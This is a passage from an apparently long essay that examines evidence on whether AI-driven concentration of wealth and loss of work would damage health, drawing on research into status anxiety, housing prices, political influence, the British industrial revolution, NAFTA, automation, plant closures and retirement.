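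The theory also has to explain why average health would fall, since a bigger gap might benefit people at the top as much as it hurts those at the bottom. Wilkinson and Pickett answer that almost everyone is worse off. They cite a survey of 35,634 adults in 31 European countries that asked whether people agreed that "Some people look down on me because of my job situation or income." Poorer people agreed more often in every country, but people at every income level, including the highest, were more likely to agree in more unequal countries. The survey measured this anxiety about status at one point in time, and unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways.

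Wilkinson and Pickett report that heart disease, which is much more common among the poor, tends to kill more people in unequal countries, while breast and prostate cancer, which have little or no social gradient, do not. They infer that inequality strengthens the effect of status on health, but the poverty hypothesis predicts much the same pattern.

A study of more than 30,000 people in Britain comes closer to isolating rank. People's position in the income order among others of the same region, age or education predicted their mental distress better than their income did, both at a given time and over the years. This supports the idea that rank matters, but it is hard to apply to a forecast about AI, because a widening gap leaves everyone's position unchanged.

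The theory also implies that stress should explain more of the link between income and health in more unequal countries. *Is the mediating effect of psychosocial stress on the income–health relationship moderated* tests this with a survey of 20 European countries. In every country, stress accounted for some or all of the link between income and self-rated health. It seemed to matter somewhat more where inequality was greater, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 countries, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

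In *Income inequality and health*, Pickett and Wilkinson (2015) nevertheless conclude that the evidence as a whole strongly suggests that income inequality has a causal effect on population health. They blame poor methods for most of the studies that found no effect, such as measuring inequality over too small an area or following people too briefly. Lynch and colleagues had read the earlier evidence very differently. The main way to decide between the two readings is to compare people with the same income in more and less equal places.

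Much also depends on whom people compare themselves with. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that people use several comparison groups at once and that their anxiety about status doesn't consistently match their rank. A few trillionaires might trouble people very little if most compare themselves with neighbours and friends, but the gap at the top could matter a great deal if they spend hours a day watching how the owners of AI live.

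### When everyone has the goods

In *Inequality in abundance* (2022), the law professor Stephanie Plamondon applies Wilkinson and Pickett's theory to a world of cheap technology. Plamondon doubts that everyone would get access to the new goods, but argues that the harms of inequality would persist even if they did. Poor Americans already have televisions, mobile phones and microwaves they might not have been able to afford 20 years earlier, yet the country still has the violence and poor health typical of unequal societies. Plamondon concludes that these problems come from mistrust and competition for status, which more goods will not end.

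One of Plamondon's examples is a study of millions of flights, in which passengers caused disturbances almost four times as often on planes with a first-class section. The risk roughly doubled again when economy passengers had to walk past first class to reach their seats. Few people on a plane are truly poor, so the example illustrates how visible differences in rank can upset people who lack nothing essential. But an outburst is not an illness, and these passengers were exposed to the difference in rank only briefly.

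The example of televisions and phones is also weaker than it seems, because poor Americans may own both and still struggle to pay for housing or a doctor. Their poor health therefore doesn't show that status is to blame. An AI boom that made housing and medicine as cheap as televisions would be a much better test. Plamondon accepts that wider access to useful goods, including medical care, would almost certainly make people better off. So the argument is mainly that unequal abundance would be less healthy than equal abundance. It gives much less reason to think that people would be sicker than they are today, although Plamondon suggests that visible abundance could worsen envy and mistrust.

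Positional goods, such as the hilltop plots in Deaton's example, can't become abundant. The economist Fred Hirsch gave them their name in the 1970s. When everyone competes harder for them, nobody gains, just as nobody sees better when a whole crowd stands on tiptoe. Another economist, Robert Frank, has argued that this competition becomes a costly race. When the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them feel that their own are too small and spend more, and so on down to families who can't afford it. Plamondon gives the example of Super Bowl tickets, which will be limited however productive the economy becomes. Sellers can also create scarcity on purpose by making only a few of something they could mass-produce.

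Missing out on a positional good can harm health in two ways. A hilltop plot has cleaner air, so missing out on one does harm that the resources view can explain. A designer watch has no physical health benefit, so missing out on one can harm health only if the feeling of losing does. The rank view is correct only if this second kind of harm occurs.

In April 2026 the economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gave a reason to expect people to keep competing for rank even when goods are abundant. As people grow richer, they spend more of their money on new kinds of things. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, because people can eat only so much. Imas thinks that once AI has made most products cheap, people will spend more on whatever others want and can't have. This desire is comparative, so it is hard to satisfy. As evidence, Imas told Lichtenberg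 (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, that billionaires, who can buy anything, still spend much of their time on podcasts and social media.

Imas and Kristof Madarasz also found experimentally that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Imas expects demand to move towards work in which the human is part of what people pay for, such as art, teaching and nursing.

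A commenter under the essay, evidently Trammell, questions that last step. People today are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. Status goods could also be machine-made, like a rare sports car. That would make it harder to earn a living from work valued for its human touch, but people would still compete for status.

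These experiments show that people value having what others can't, but none measured health, so they don't show that those who go without become ill. Even if people keep wanting status, money won't necessarily decide who has it. Julia Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, responds to Imas that when human company is the scarce good, there need not be a single ranking, because every field has its own stars. Someone with an ordinary income might then be the best baker in town or the most admired player in a chess club. The more such rankings there are, the less people would judge their own standing by wealth, even if the wealth gap were enormous.

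## The view that concentrated wealth harms health through prices, politics and public services

Supporters of the power view mostly agree with the resources view that health depends on what people can obtain. They expect concentrated wealth to reduce what people can obtain, even while the economy grows, so their view can be right even if nobody falls ill from feeling inferior.

*Against the international oligarchy* (Paris Manifesto, 2026), a statement backed by more than 100 researchers, reports that the richest 0.0001% of the world's households had wealth equal to 3% of a year's world output in 1987 and 17% by 2026. The signatories argue that such fortunes bring control over companies, newspapers and election campaigns, and that the owners use this control to grow richer. They are mainly worried about democracy. Linking these fortunes to other people's health takes more steps, which run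 through prices, public services and the law.

### Outbidding the poor

Suppose AI makes its owners far richer and everyone else slightly richer. The owners have limited use for more food or clothing, so they spend much of the extra money on things that nobody can produce more of, such as land in popular cities. Prices rise until some buyers drop out, usually starting with those who have the least money. Some of these things are positional goods, but many are not. A dry flat near a hospital is good for the tenant's health whether or not the neighbours have one too.

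A household with an income of 100 that pays 30 in rent has 70 left for everything else. If its income rises by 20% and its rent doubles, it has 60 left, so it has less to spend on food, heating and medicine despite its higher income. A middle-income household that spends only 15% of its income on rent would gain from the same changes, because for every 100 of its original income it would have 90 left after rent instead of 85.

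| Invented household | Before | Rent doubles | Rent doubles, other prices fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Rent | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Left for everything else | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| What that buys, at the old prices | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The last column matters most for AI. If everything except housing becomes more than about 14% cheaper, the household comes out ahead despite its rent. AI-driven abundance should lower prices much further than that, so a doubling of rent would not be enough to make people poorer. But if rent rises above the household's whole income, cheaper goods can't make up for it, and free medical advice does little for people who have lost their homes.

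How likely that is depends on whether supply can grow. The Paris Manifesto criticises data centres for using so much energy and water, and households may have to compete with them for both. Companies can build more power stations, though, and robots could build more flats. But they can't make more land in central London, or put up flats where planning rules forbid them. Existing homeowners often defend such rules, and most of them aren't billionaires, so high rents are partly a political problem that the very rich did not create alone.

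### Leaving shared services

A family that uses private doctors, private schools and bottled water loses little when the public versions get worse. It still pays taxes for those public services, so it has a reason to support politicians who promise to cut those taxes. The services then deteriorate, the next-richest families leave, and the people who remain have less money and influence to defend them.

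World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026) describes a "separatism of the global rich". It also reports that unequal access to public services and jobs, and unequal exposure to trade, have divided big cities from smaller towns and weakened the coalitions that redistribution needs. If so, poor public services can lead to further decline, because the people who get them may stop voting together for better ones.

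Rich patients do no harm simply by switching to private care. If they keep paying their taxes, the public hospital has the same budget and fewer patients. The damage comes when they refuse to pay for public care, so the argument needs evidence that people who leave also succeed in cutting the public budget.

### Influence over the rules

Donations are the most obvious way to turn money into political influence. LSE Inequalities' *An extreme wealth line is not a cap on wealth* (2025) adds ownership of the media, the election of very rich people to office, and the habit of anticipating what powerful people want. This last route leaves no trace, because a minister who never proposes a pollution limit because a major employer would object has taken no money and broken no law.

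Many such rules affect health, including those on air pollution, tobacco and the price of medicine. In 2003, after heavy lobbying by drug companies, Congress added drug coverage to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and barred it from negotiating prices. Congress partly lifted the ban in 2022. Some patients skip doses of drugs they can't afford, so a rule like this can make people ill without changing anyone's income.

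Such cases show that industries have influence, but they don't quite show that concentrated personal wealth does. A tobacco company owned by a million pensioners would lobby just as hard against a smoking ban. The power view also depends on the claim that business has more political influence when fewer people own it. That is plausible, since one owner can act faster than a million, but it is harder to demonstrate than industry influence.

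### Britain's industrial revolution

Supporters of the power view have a historical case in which all of this seemed to happen together. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. The difference went to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

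Allen attributes the delay in wage growth to a shortage of capital, not to anyone's wrongdoing. New machines made capital more productive, so profits rose. Workers saved little, so the money for more machines had to come from those profits, and for decades there was too little capital to make full use of the new technology. Once investment caught up, wages grew as well. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

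Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using newer data, Crafts finds that workers' share of national income was 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Crafts attributes the lag in wages to prices. Mill owners paid wages out of cloth sales, and cloth was getting cheaper, so they had to sell more and more of it to pay the same wage, but that wage bought workers little more food or housing. Crafts also points out that such fast population growth would probably have lowered wages in earlier centuries.

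Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a historical example of machines taking labour's share. If he is right, it is a better example of the price problem. Factories made some goods far cheaper, but the prices of the things workers spent most of their money on did not fall as much. Allen finds that land rents rose only slowly, so landlords weren't the main cause. Politics played some part, because until 1846 the Corn Laws kept out grain imports and kept food prices up, which benefited the landowners who dominated Parliament. It took another wealthy group, the urban manufacturers, to defeat the laws.

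Changes in health are harder to establish. *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (Floud, 2011) reports that average male height rose with each decade of birth up to the late 1820s, apart from a possible interruption around the Napoleonic Wars. Men born from the 1830s to the early 1850s were shorter. Height reflects how well children eat and how often they are ill, so this looks like a real decline in childhood health. However, the measurements come largely from army volunteers and prisoners, and the kind of man who enlisted may have changed.

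National life expectancy had been rising, but it stalled from about 1820 until the 1870s. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s.

Szreter, in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, blames politics. For two centuries every English parish had taxed property to support its poor, and by the seventeenth century the English no longer died in famines. In 1834 Parliament decided that this system encouraged idleness, and it sent the unemployed to workhouses. Spending on the poor fell from about 2% of national income to 1%. An 1848 law was meant to make the large towns build sewers and supply clean water, but the local property owners who would have had to pay refused. Those who could afford it moved their families to the suburbs. This almost exactly matches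 the power view's account of public services, except that the people who blocked the sewers were mostly small property owners rather than magnates.

Szreter dates the recovery to the late 1860s. Parliament extended the vote to many working men, and a group of rich industrialists in Birmingham, led by the screw manufacturer Joseph Chamberlain, decided that a great city ought to look after its poor. Chamberlain's council borrowed money to take over local monopolies and spent the profits on public services. Other cities copied Birmingham, and from the 1870s life expectancy rose to levels never before reached in Britain.

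### Did politics cause the deaths?

Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, found that the pattern of deaths doesn't fit Szreter's account well. The estimate for large towns in the 1830s is based on Glasgow alone, and the estimate for the 1840s is based on Liverpool and Manchester. Deaths did rise, mostly among children aged one to four, but they rose in the English countryside and Sweden too. Stockholm had the same increase although its economy and population barely grew. British towns had also grown very fast between 1780 and 1820 while becoming healthier.

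Davenport's main suspect is scarlet fever, which seems to have become much deadlier around 1830 and milder again after 1870. It caused about 15% of deaths among English children aged one to four in the 1860s, but less than 4% by the 1880s. Deaths from it fell by about 90% between the 1860s and the 1900s in both crowded and sparsely populated districts, so it is hard to credit town councils with the decline. Davenport can't say how much of the overall rise scarlet fever explains, because records of causes of death are sparse before the late 1840s.

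There is stronger evidence that public spending saved lives later on. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, compared English towns and found that investment in water was associated with fewer deaths among infants and children between 1845 and 1884. After 1880, investment in sewers was associated with lower overall death rates. Refusing to build them probably led to more deaths, even if scarlet fever caused many of the deaths in the meantime.

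Whether giving poorer people more power led to more building is less clear. Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, followed 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. Spending per head on public goods, mostly water, sewers and streets, was highest where about half of adult men could vote. In towns where more men could vote, spending was lower by up to a quarter of the typical town's level. Chapman suggests that the poorest voters needed money for food more than sewers, so they sided with the rich against higher taxes.

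This contradicts Szreter, who credits working-class voters with outvoting the shopkeepers who had opposed spending. It also complicates the power view, because spreading political power more widely doesn't always produce healthier policy. However, the towns had to pay for everything out of local taxes and couldn't legally spend money on welfare. If wealth from AI paid for the sewers, poor voters would have no such reason to vote against them.

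### America falls behind

In 1980, life expectancy in the United States was within about a year of the average for other rich countries. By 2019 it was more than three years below that average, although the United States spent far more per person on healthcare than any of the others. Supporters of the power view often cite this gap because it opened in the same decades that American incomes and wealth became much more concentrated.

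There is no agreed figure for how much of the gap is due to policy. One of the larger estimates comes from the sociologist Jennifer Karas Montez and colleagues, who in 2020 compared American states' policies between 1970 and 2014, including those on tobacco, labour, guns and the environment. They estimated that if every state had the health advantages of the states with more liberal policies, women would live 2.8 years longer and men 2.1 years longer. That would have closed much of the gap. But states with different policies also differ in other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one policy, such as a tobacco tax.

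Smoking is the main rival explanation. Samuel Preston and colleagues estimated that smoking accounted for about 40% of the American shortfall in life expectancy at age 50 among men in 2003, and nearly 80% among women. Americans had smoked heavily decades earlier, when incomes were more equal. Tobacco companies fought regulation throughout those decades, so political influence contributed to the harm, but the recent rise of billionaires did not. More recently, drug overdoses and other "deaths of despair" have added to the gap.

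There is reasonable evidence that policy shortens American lives, but much weaker evidence that concentrated wealth produced that policy. Some of the states with the lowest life expectancy, such as Mississippi and West Virginia, have few very rich residents. National donors can influence policy in states where they don't live, but voters' own opinions about guns, taxes and government can also influence it.

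### The Swedish exception

Sweden's example suggests that concentrated wealth doesn't reliably damage public services, and that a country can have very rich owners and a healthy population as long as those services keep working. Wealth in Sweden is about as unequal as in the United States, with a Gini coefficient of around 0.75 by the bank UBS's estimate for 2023, yet Swedes live nearly five years longer than Americans. Sweden has universal healthcare, and its incomes after taxes and benefits are much more equal than American ones.

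The wealth figures overstate the contrast a little. Many Swedes have few assets because they can count on a pension, healthcare and free university, and so have less need to save. Someone with no savings is much more secure in Stockholm than in Houston. On balance this supports the Swedish case, because it means that a household's wealth can be a poor guide to what it can obtain.

A supporter of the power view could reply that Sweden built its welfare state when unions were strong, and that wealth takes time to weaken such institutions. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, which suggests that rich Swedes, or the fear that they would leave, do influence policy. The widening health gap that Hagen and colleagues found in Sweden is weaker support, because it began while incomes were still becoming more equal. Swedish healthcare also remains universal after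 two decades without those taxes. The reply would be more convincing if its supporters could say how long the damage should take.

### States that no longer need workers

Sweden's business owners and government still need Swedish workers. Some writers on AI think this kind of need is the real reason governments look after people's health. An industrial country needs fit, educated workers, taxes on their wages, and soldiers, and its workers can go on strike. If AI did the work, fought the wars and generated the revenue, a government could neglect its people without becoming poorer or weaker. A government that spent the money on more AI might overtake one that spent it on hospitals.

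British history gives this some support. Chamberlain and the other Birmingham reformers ran factories, knew the people who worked in them and met them in the streets. Unions helped to win working men the vote. An owner of data centres might never meet the people who depend on a city's clinics, and would not need their labour. Allen's pause also ended because new capital eventually raised the value of workers. If machines can do whole jobs, as in Trammell's argument, more capital no longer has that effect, and a new pause might not end on its own. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". Hinton blames the economic system rather than the technology.

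Governments funded by oil are a partial precedent for AI-driven abundance, because they have little need for their citizens' taxes. Several have let their people stay poor and sick. Norway spent its oil money on generous public services, and its people are among the longest-lived in the world, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. If AI makes healthcare very cheap, even a government that cares only slightly about its people might provide it, though it would be less likely to give them well-placed land that its richest supporters also want.

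Retired people are perhaps the best evidence against the forecast. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, but politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions or healthcare because pensioners vote, and because most younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. People who had lost their jobs to AI could vote too, and would outnumber pensioners. But today's pensioners live in countries where nurses, police officers and soldiers can still refuse to work, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when its government could manage without nearly all of these workers.

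## The view that losing work damages health even when income is replaced

Suppose a government no longer needed its workers but kept paying them their old wages. According to the work view, many of them would still become less healthy, because a job gives people more than money.

In a classic study, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues looked at how people in the Austrian village of Marienthal used their free time after its textile mill closed around 1930. They found that the villagers did less than before. The villagers borrowed about half as many library books, although the library had stopped charging for them, and most of the men no longer carried a watch. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a place in society, and regular activity. A club or a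 church can provide some of these, but a job provides them even to people who would never seek them out.

Marienthal was also very poor. Benefits were small and many families' payments ran out, so we can't tell from the village whether people suffered from losing their work or from losing their wages.

*Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) applies the same idea to AI. It argues that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would meet only one of the many needs that work meets. The article is a commentary with no new data, and it concedes that purposeful activity need not be paid. If people mainly need structure and company, a rich society could provide both without jobs, but if they need to feel that others depend on their work, that would be much harder to provide once machines did the work better.

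### Deaths of despair

Anne Case and Angus Deaton's research is the best-known modern application of the work view. In 2015 they reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, while death rates in other rich countries kept falling. Drug overdoses, suicide and alcoholic liver disease, which they called "deaths of despair", accounted for much of the rise. Death rates rose most among people without a university degree. Case and Deaton argue that as good jobs for these people slowly disappeared, they lost marriages, union membership and a respected place in their towns as well as pay. They doubt that income alone explains the rise in deaths, partly because Black Americans' incomes also stagnated in those years while their death rates fell.

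If despair was the cause, worsening mental health should account for much of the rise in deaths. In *"Despair" and Death in the United States*, the economist Christopher Ruhm (2024) found that mental health worsened between 1993 and 2019 in every group he examined. He found that this raised death rates, especially among white Americans of prime working age, but was not the main explanation for the rise. Ruhm would still count drug deaths, and possibly alcohol deaths, as deaths of despair, but he would replace suicide with heart disease, lung disease and murder.

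This weakens the psychological part of Case and Deaton's account more than the economic part. Losing a factory job could still lead to death from smoking or a heart attack in someone who never reported poor mental health. *Decomposing County-Level Working-Age Mortality Trends in the United States* links manufacturing decline to deaths. In rural Tennessee, for example, it attributes about 15 extra working-age deaths per 100,000 people to the loss of manufacturing jobs between about 2000 and 2016. But counties that lost factories differed from others in many ways, so a better test would compare otherwise similar places that the same event affected unequally.

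### What a trade agreement did to American death rates

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was such an event. From January 1994 it gradually removed tariffs between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and some American factories suddenly faced much cheaper competitors. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, compared 722 local labour markets between 1986 and 2008. They measured how exposed each area was by adding up, over all its industries:

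share of the area's jobs in the industry × Mexico's export strength in the industry × US tariff on its Mexican goods

Mexico's export strength in an industry is its share of world exports in that industry divided by its share of all world exports, excluding sales to the United States. In a made-up example, two towns each have a fifth of their workers in factories. One makes clothes, for which Mexico's export strength is 2 and the tariff is 10%. The other makes aircraft parts, for which the export strength is 0.5 and the tariff is 2%. The first town scores 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4 and the second 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, so the clothing town is twenty times as exposed, although both depend equally on factories. Manufacturing was in trouble for other reasons too, so the study mostly compares areas that had similar amounts of manufacturing but made different things.

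Before 1994, death rates followed the same path in areas more and less exposed to NAFTA. Afterwards, as tariffs fell and jobs disappeared, they rose steadily in the more exposed areas relative to the others. Over the 15 years from 1994, age-adjusted annual mortality in the most exposed quarter of areas was 1.9% higher than it would have been at the least exposed quarter's level of exposure. In an area of average exposure, NAFTA raised mortality by 0.68%, or roughly six extra deaths a year per 100,000 people. The gap between the most and least exposed quarters was 8.9% among men who were 25 to 44 when the agreement began, who also lost the most jobs.

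Deaths of despair rose but made up a very small share of all deaths. Deaths from most other major causes, particularly infectious disease, also rose, and more people smoked.

The work view does not easily explain the ages of those who died. About half of the extra deaths from NAFTA were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had a job to lose, while men aged 25 to 64 accounted for about a third. Women, mostly widows, accounted for three-quarters of the extra deaths among the elderly. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that these women had relied on money from children or grandchildren who were now out of work. In national surveys, widows over 65 receive about twice as much from younger relatives as married women of the same age. If that is what happened, many of the extra deaths occurred because families had less money, as the resources view would predict.

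Cheaper imports benefited the whole country, which a comparison between areas can't capture. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore weighed the extra deaths they estimated against an earlier estimate that NAFTA permanently raised real wages by 0.11%. They calculate that, for a 45-year-old man, the extra risk of death turns that gain into a loss of 0.17% to 0.45% of lifetime consumption, depending on the value placed on a year of life. They call the calculation highly stylised. NAFTA's small gain also makes it very different from AI-driven abundance, in which prices would fall far more.

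### Why recessions seem to save lives

The NAFTA results seem to contradict a large body of research, starting with Ruhm's 2000 study, in which American death rates fall during recessions. Finkelstein and colleagues tried to explain both findings. They estimated how deaths changed when each of four sources of job loss lowered the employment rate (jobs per 100 people aged 16 and over) by one point.

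| Cause of the fall in employment | Share of the fall in manufacturing | Change in the death rate per one-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local ups and downs | 33% | −0.35% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Competition from Mexico after NAFTA | over 80% | +1.44% |
| Competition from China | over 90% | +1.54% |

So a one-point fall in employment due to trade raised deaths by about 1.5%, while one due to recession lowered them by about 0.5%. The share of lost jobs that were in manufacturing may explain the difference, but trade shocks and recessions also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of manufacturing, Finkelstein and colleagues used only the Great Recession, which cut many factory jobs in some areas and many retail or construction jobs in others. A one-point fall in manufacturing employment raised the death rate by 1.4%, while a one-point fall in other employment lowered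 it by 1.1%.

They then used the recession figures to predict the effects of the two trade shocks. They predicted that mortality would rise 1.1% for each percentage point of employment lost to NAFTA, and it actually rose 1.4%. For China, they predicted 1.4%, and the actual rise was 1.5%. These predictions are impressively close, since they used no data on how trade affected deaths.

It is unclear why factory job losses matter so much. Finkelstein and colleagues found that job losses in manufacturing were associated with more deaths, and losses elsewhere with fewer, both among men of prime working age and among everyone else. So the large number of such men in manufacturing doesn't seem to explain the difference. They also suggest that factory jobs were unusually good, with unions, high wages and long tenure, so the people who lost them had more to lose. If so, the harm depends on what other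 work people could get, and money would again be a large part of it.

### Robots and the safety net

Industrial robots are closer to AI than imports are. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American areas between 1993 and 2007, using differences in automation that local health could not have caused. More robots led to more deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54. Overdoses, suicide, murder and heart disease all contributed, though their contributions varied by age and sex. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men in that age group, and four more per 100,000 women.

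Among middle-aged men, robots led to fewer extra deaths from suicide and overdoses in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid. The harm was greater in states with low minimum wages or "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions.

Unemployment benefits replace income without giving people a sense of purpose, so if they prevent suicides, part of the harm attributed to lost purpose must have come from losing money or fearing its loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because generous states differ from others in many respects. There is also some support for the view that work itself matters. In an earlier brief, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien reported that strong social ties also appeared to reduce the harm from automation, as Jahoda would have expected if friends and clubs can partly replace colleagues.

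### Losing a job in a generous country

Studies of plant closures can distinguish people who lost a job from those who merely lived nearby, which studies of whole areas can't do. They also avoid much of the problem of reverse causation, where poor health leads to job loss, because a closure puts everyone at the plant out of work, whether sick or healthy.

The best-known study, *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), examined men in Pennsylvania who had worked for their employers for many years before losing their jobs in mass layoffs or closures in the 1970s and 1980s. It found that their death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs and still 10–15% higher after 20 years. If the effect lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The effect was larger among men who could expect to lose more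 earnings. American workers who lost their jobs this way also lost a lot of income, and often their health insurance, so the resources view can explain much of the effect.

Denmark has free healthcare and a large welfare state. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) followed about 33,000 Danish men with steady jobs whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002, and compared them with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. The men whose workplaces closed had an 84% higher risk of death in the year of the closure, 17% higher over ten years and 10% higher over twenty. If 10,000 such men lost their jobs, 137 would die within four years instead of 101. Heart attacks and strokes would cause about 12 of the 36 extra deaths, and alcohol and suicide about five each.

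Browning and Heinesen estimate that these effects are about half the size of the American ones, and suggest that the welfare state may be one reason. The welfare state did not replace all the lost income. The men's earnings fell by 13% in the year of the closure and were still 8.5% lower after ten years.

An earlier Danish study, *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006), seems to disagree. It found that losing a job did not increase hospital admissions for stress-related disease. The later study, which had far more data, also found no increase in hospital treatment for heart attacks and strokes, but it did find an increase in deaths. Many people who have a severe heart attack or stroke die before they reach a hospital, so hospital records can miss some of these cases. In Sweden, *Alcohol related morbidity and mortality following involuntary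 job loss* (2015) found more hospital stays and deaths due to alcohol among both men and women in the 12 years after a closure.

The Dutch evidence comes closest to testing the claim about replaced income. Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015), in *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, studied men aged 45 to 59 whose firms closed suddenly between 2003 and 2005. These men could draw 70% of their final wage for up to five years, and many also received severance pay. Even so, job loss raised their risk of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, or 34%, and their risk of dying in the first year by 86%. The five-year estimate was 46% before the researchers adjusted for closing firms already having less healthy workers, a difference that may have inflated estimates in other studies.

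Few of these men can have become poor within a year, so it is hard to attribute that jump to material hardship. Strokes were an important cause, which points to stress. That stress may still have been about money, since a man of 55 on 70% of his old wage, no longer building up his occupational pension, has good reason to worry about future losses. The effect was smaller among higher earners, and Bloemen and colleagues suggest that even a slight drop in income could leave some lower earners unable to cover their daily expenses.

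The Dutch result is also fragile. It rests on 232 deaths among the men who lost their jobs, and it disappears when the sample includes men who had spent only one to four years with their firm. Bloemen and colleagues found no effect among men whose firms went bankrupt, who rarely got severance pay. If lost income alone explained the deaths, those men should have fared worst. But there were too few of them to rule out either a large harm or no harm.

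None of these studies measures how a life without work affects people. Most of the Danish men found a new job immediately, yet the group's extra risk of death, compared with men whose workplaces stayed open, was greatest in the first year. That looks like the effect of a shock from the dismissal itself, the uncertainty and the search for a new job. AI could cause that shock for a great many people, but it would pass, and the Danish result is little evidence of what happens to someone who has been comfortably out of work for a decade.

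### Retirement

Retired people have permanently stopped working, but they usually have a secure income and face little stigma. If the strong form of the work view is right, retiring should still make them ill. A simple comparison with people who still work can't test this, because poor health is a common reason to retire. Economists therefore look for changes in pension rules that let some people retire earlier than others.

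Studies of early retirement have produced conflicting results on mortality. In the late 1980s Austria extended unemployment benefits for older workers in certain regions, which let them stop working about three years earlier than workers elsewhere. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues found that each year of earlier exit raised men's risk of premature death by about 7%, with no significant effect on women. In the United States, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that men's death rate jumps by about 2% just after they turn 62, the age at which many claim Social Security and stop work. But Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink found that male Dutch civil servants who retired early because they unexpectedly got the chance were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within five years.

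Choice may explain some of the difference. The Dutch civil servants could turn the offer down, but the Austrian scheme covered regions where heavy industry was collapsing, and some of the men who used it probably had no real alternative. Whatever the reason, leaving work with a secure income doesn't reliably harm health, and sometimes seems to improve it. This counts against the strong form of the work view. A weaker form could still be true, in which people suffer if they are pushed out of work or have nothing to go to.

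Retirement is an imperfect guide to a world without jobs, because retired people have already had a career. A 60-year-old former engineer can still identify as an engineer, but a 25-year-old who has never had a job may find it harder to say what they are. Studies of pension rules don't cover people who have never worked.

### From factories to offices

AI has reached office work early, and most office jobs are not in manufacturing. If the American figures are taken literally, a fall in employment raises deaths only when more than about 44% of the lost jobs are in manufacturing. If the share were 10%, each percentage-point fall in employment would lower the death rate by almost 0.9%. A twenty-point fall would then cut deaths by 17%, which is not credible.

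But recessions probably save lives for reasons that mostly wouldn't apply to an AI boom. Most of the people who survive because of a recession are elderly and had no job to lose. They seem to benefit from cleaner air, because factories and traffic slow down, and perhaps from better care, since nursing homes find it easier to hire staff when other employers are cutting back. An AI boom would destroy jobs while output grew, so there is no reason to expect cleaner air. Easier hiring in nursing homes is more plausible, at least until machines do that work too.

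Recessions also end, so people who lose their jobs in one can reasonably hope to find similar work again, but an accountant whose profession has disappeared cannot. In this respect AI would be more like NAFTA, whose effect on deaths grew for 15 years. And if factory closures were deadly because the jobs were so much better than the alternatives, losing well-paid office jobs could be deadly too, since a programmer who ends up stacking shelves loses at least as much as a steelworker who does.

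Norwegian records offer some evidence on office work. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, scored the occupations of nearly 800,000 people in 2003 by how routine they were, counting repetitive mental tasks as well as manual ones. For each standard deviation increase in routineness, men were 6.7% more likely to have died by 2019 and women 5.5% more likely. Comparing brothers gave almost the same figure for men, so family background is probably not the explanation. The link was weaker among people with more education. Among women, it also nearly disappeared when the study used an index closer to AI, designed to capture which jobs machine learning might automate.

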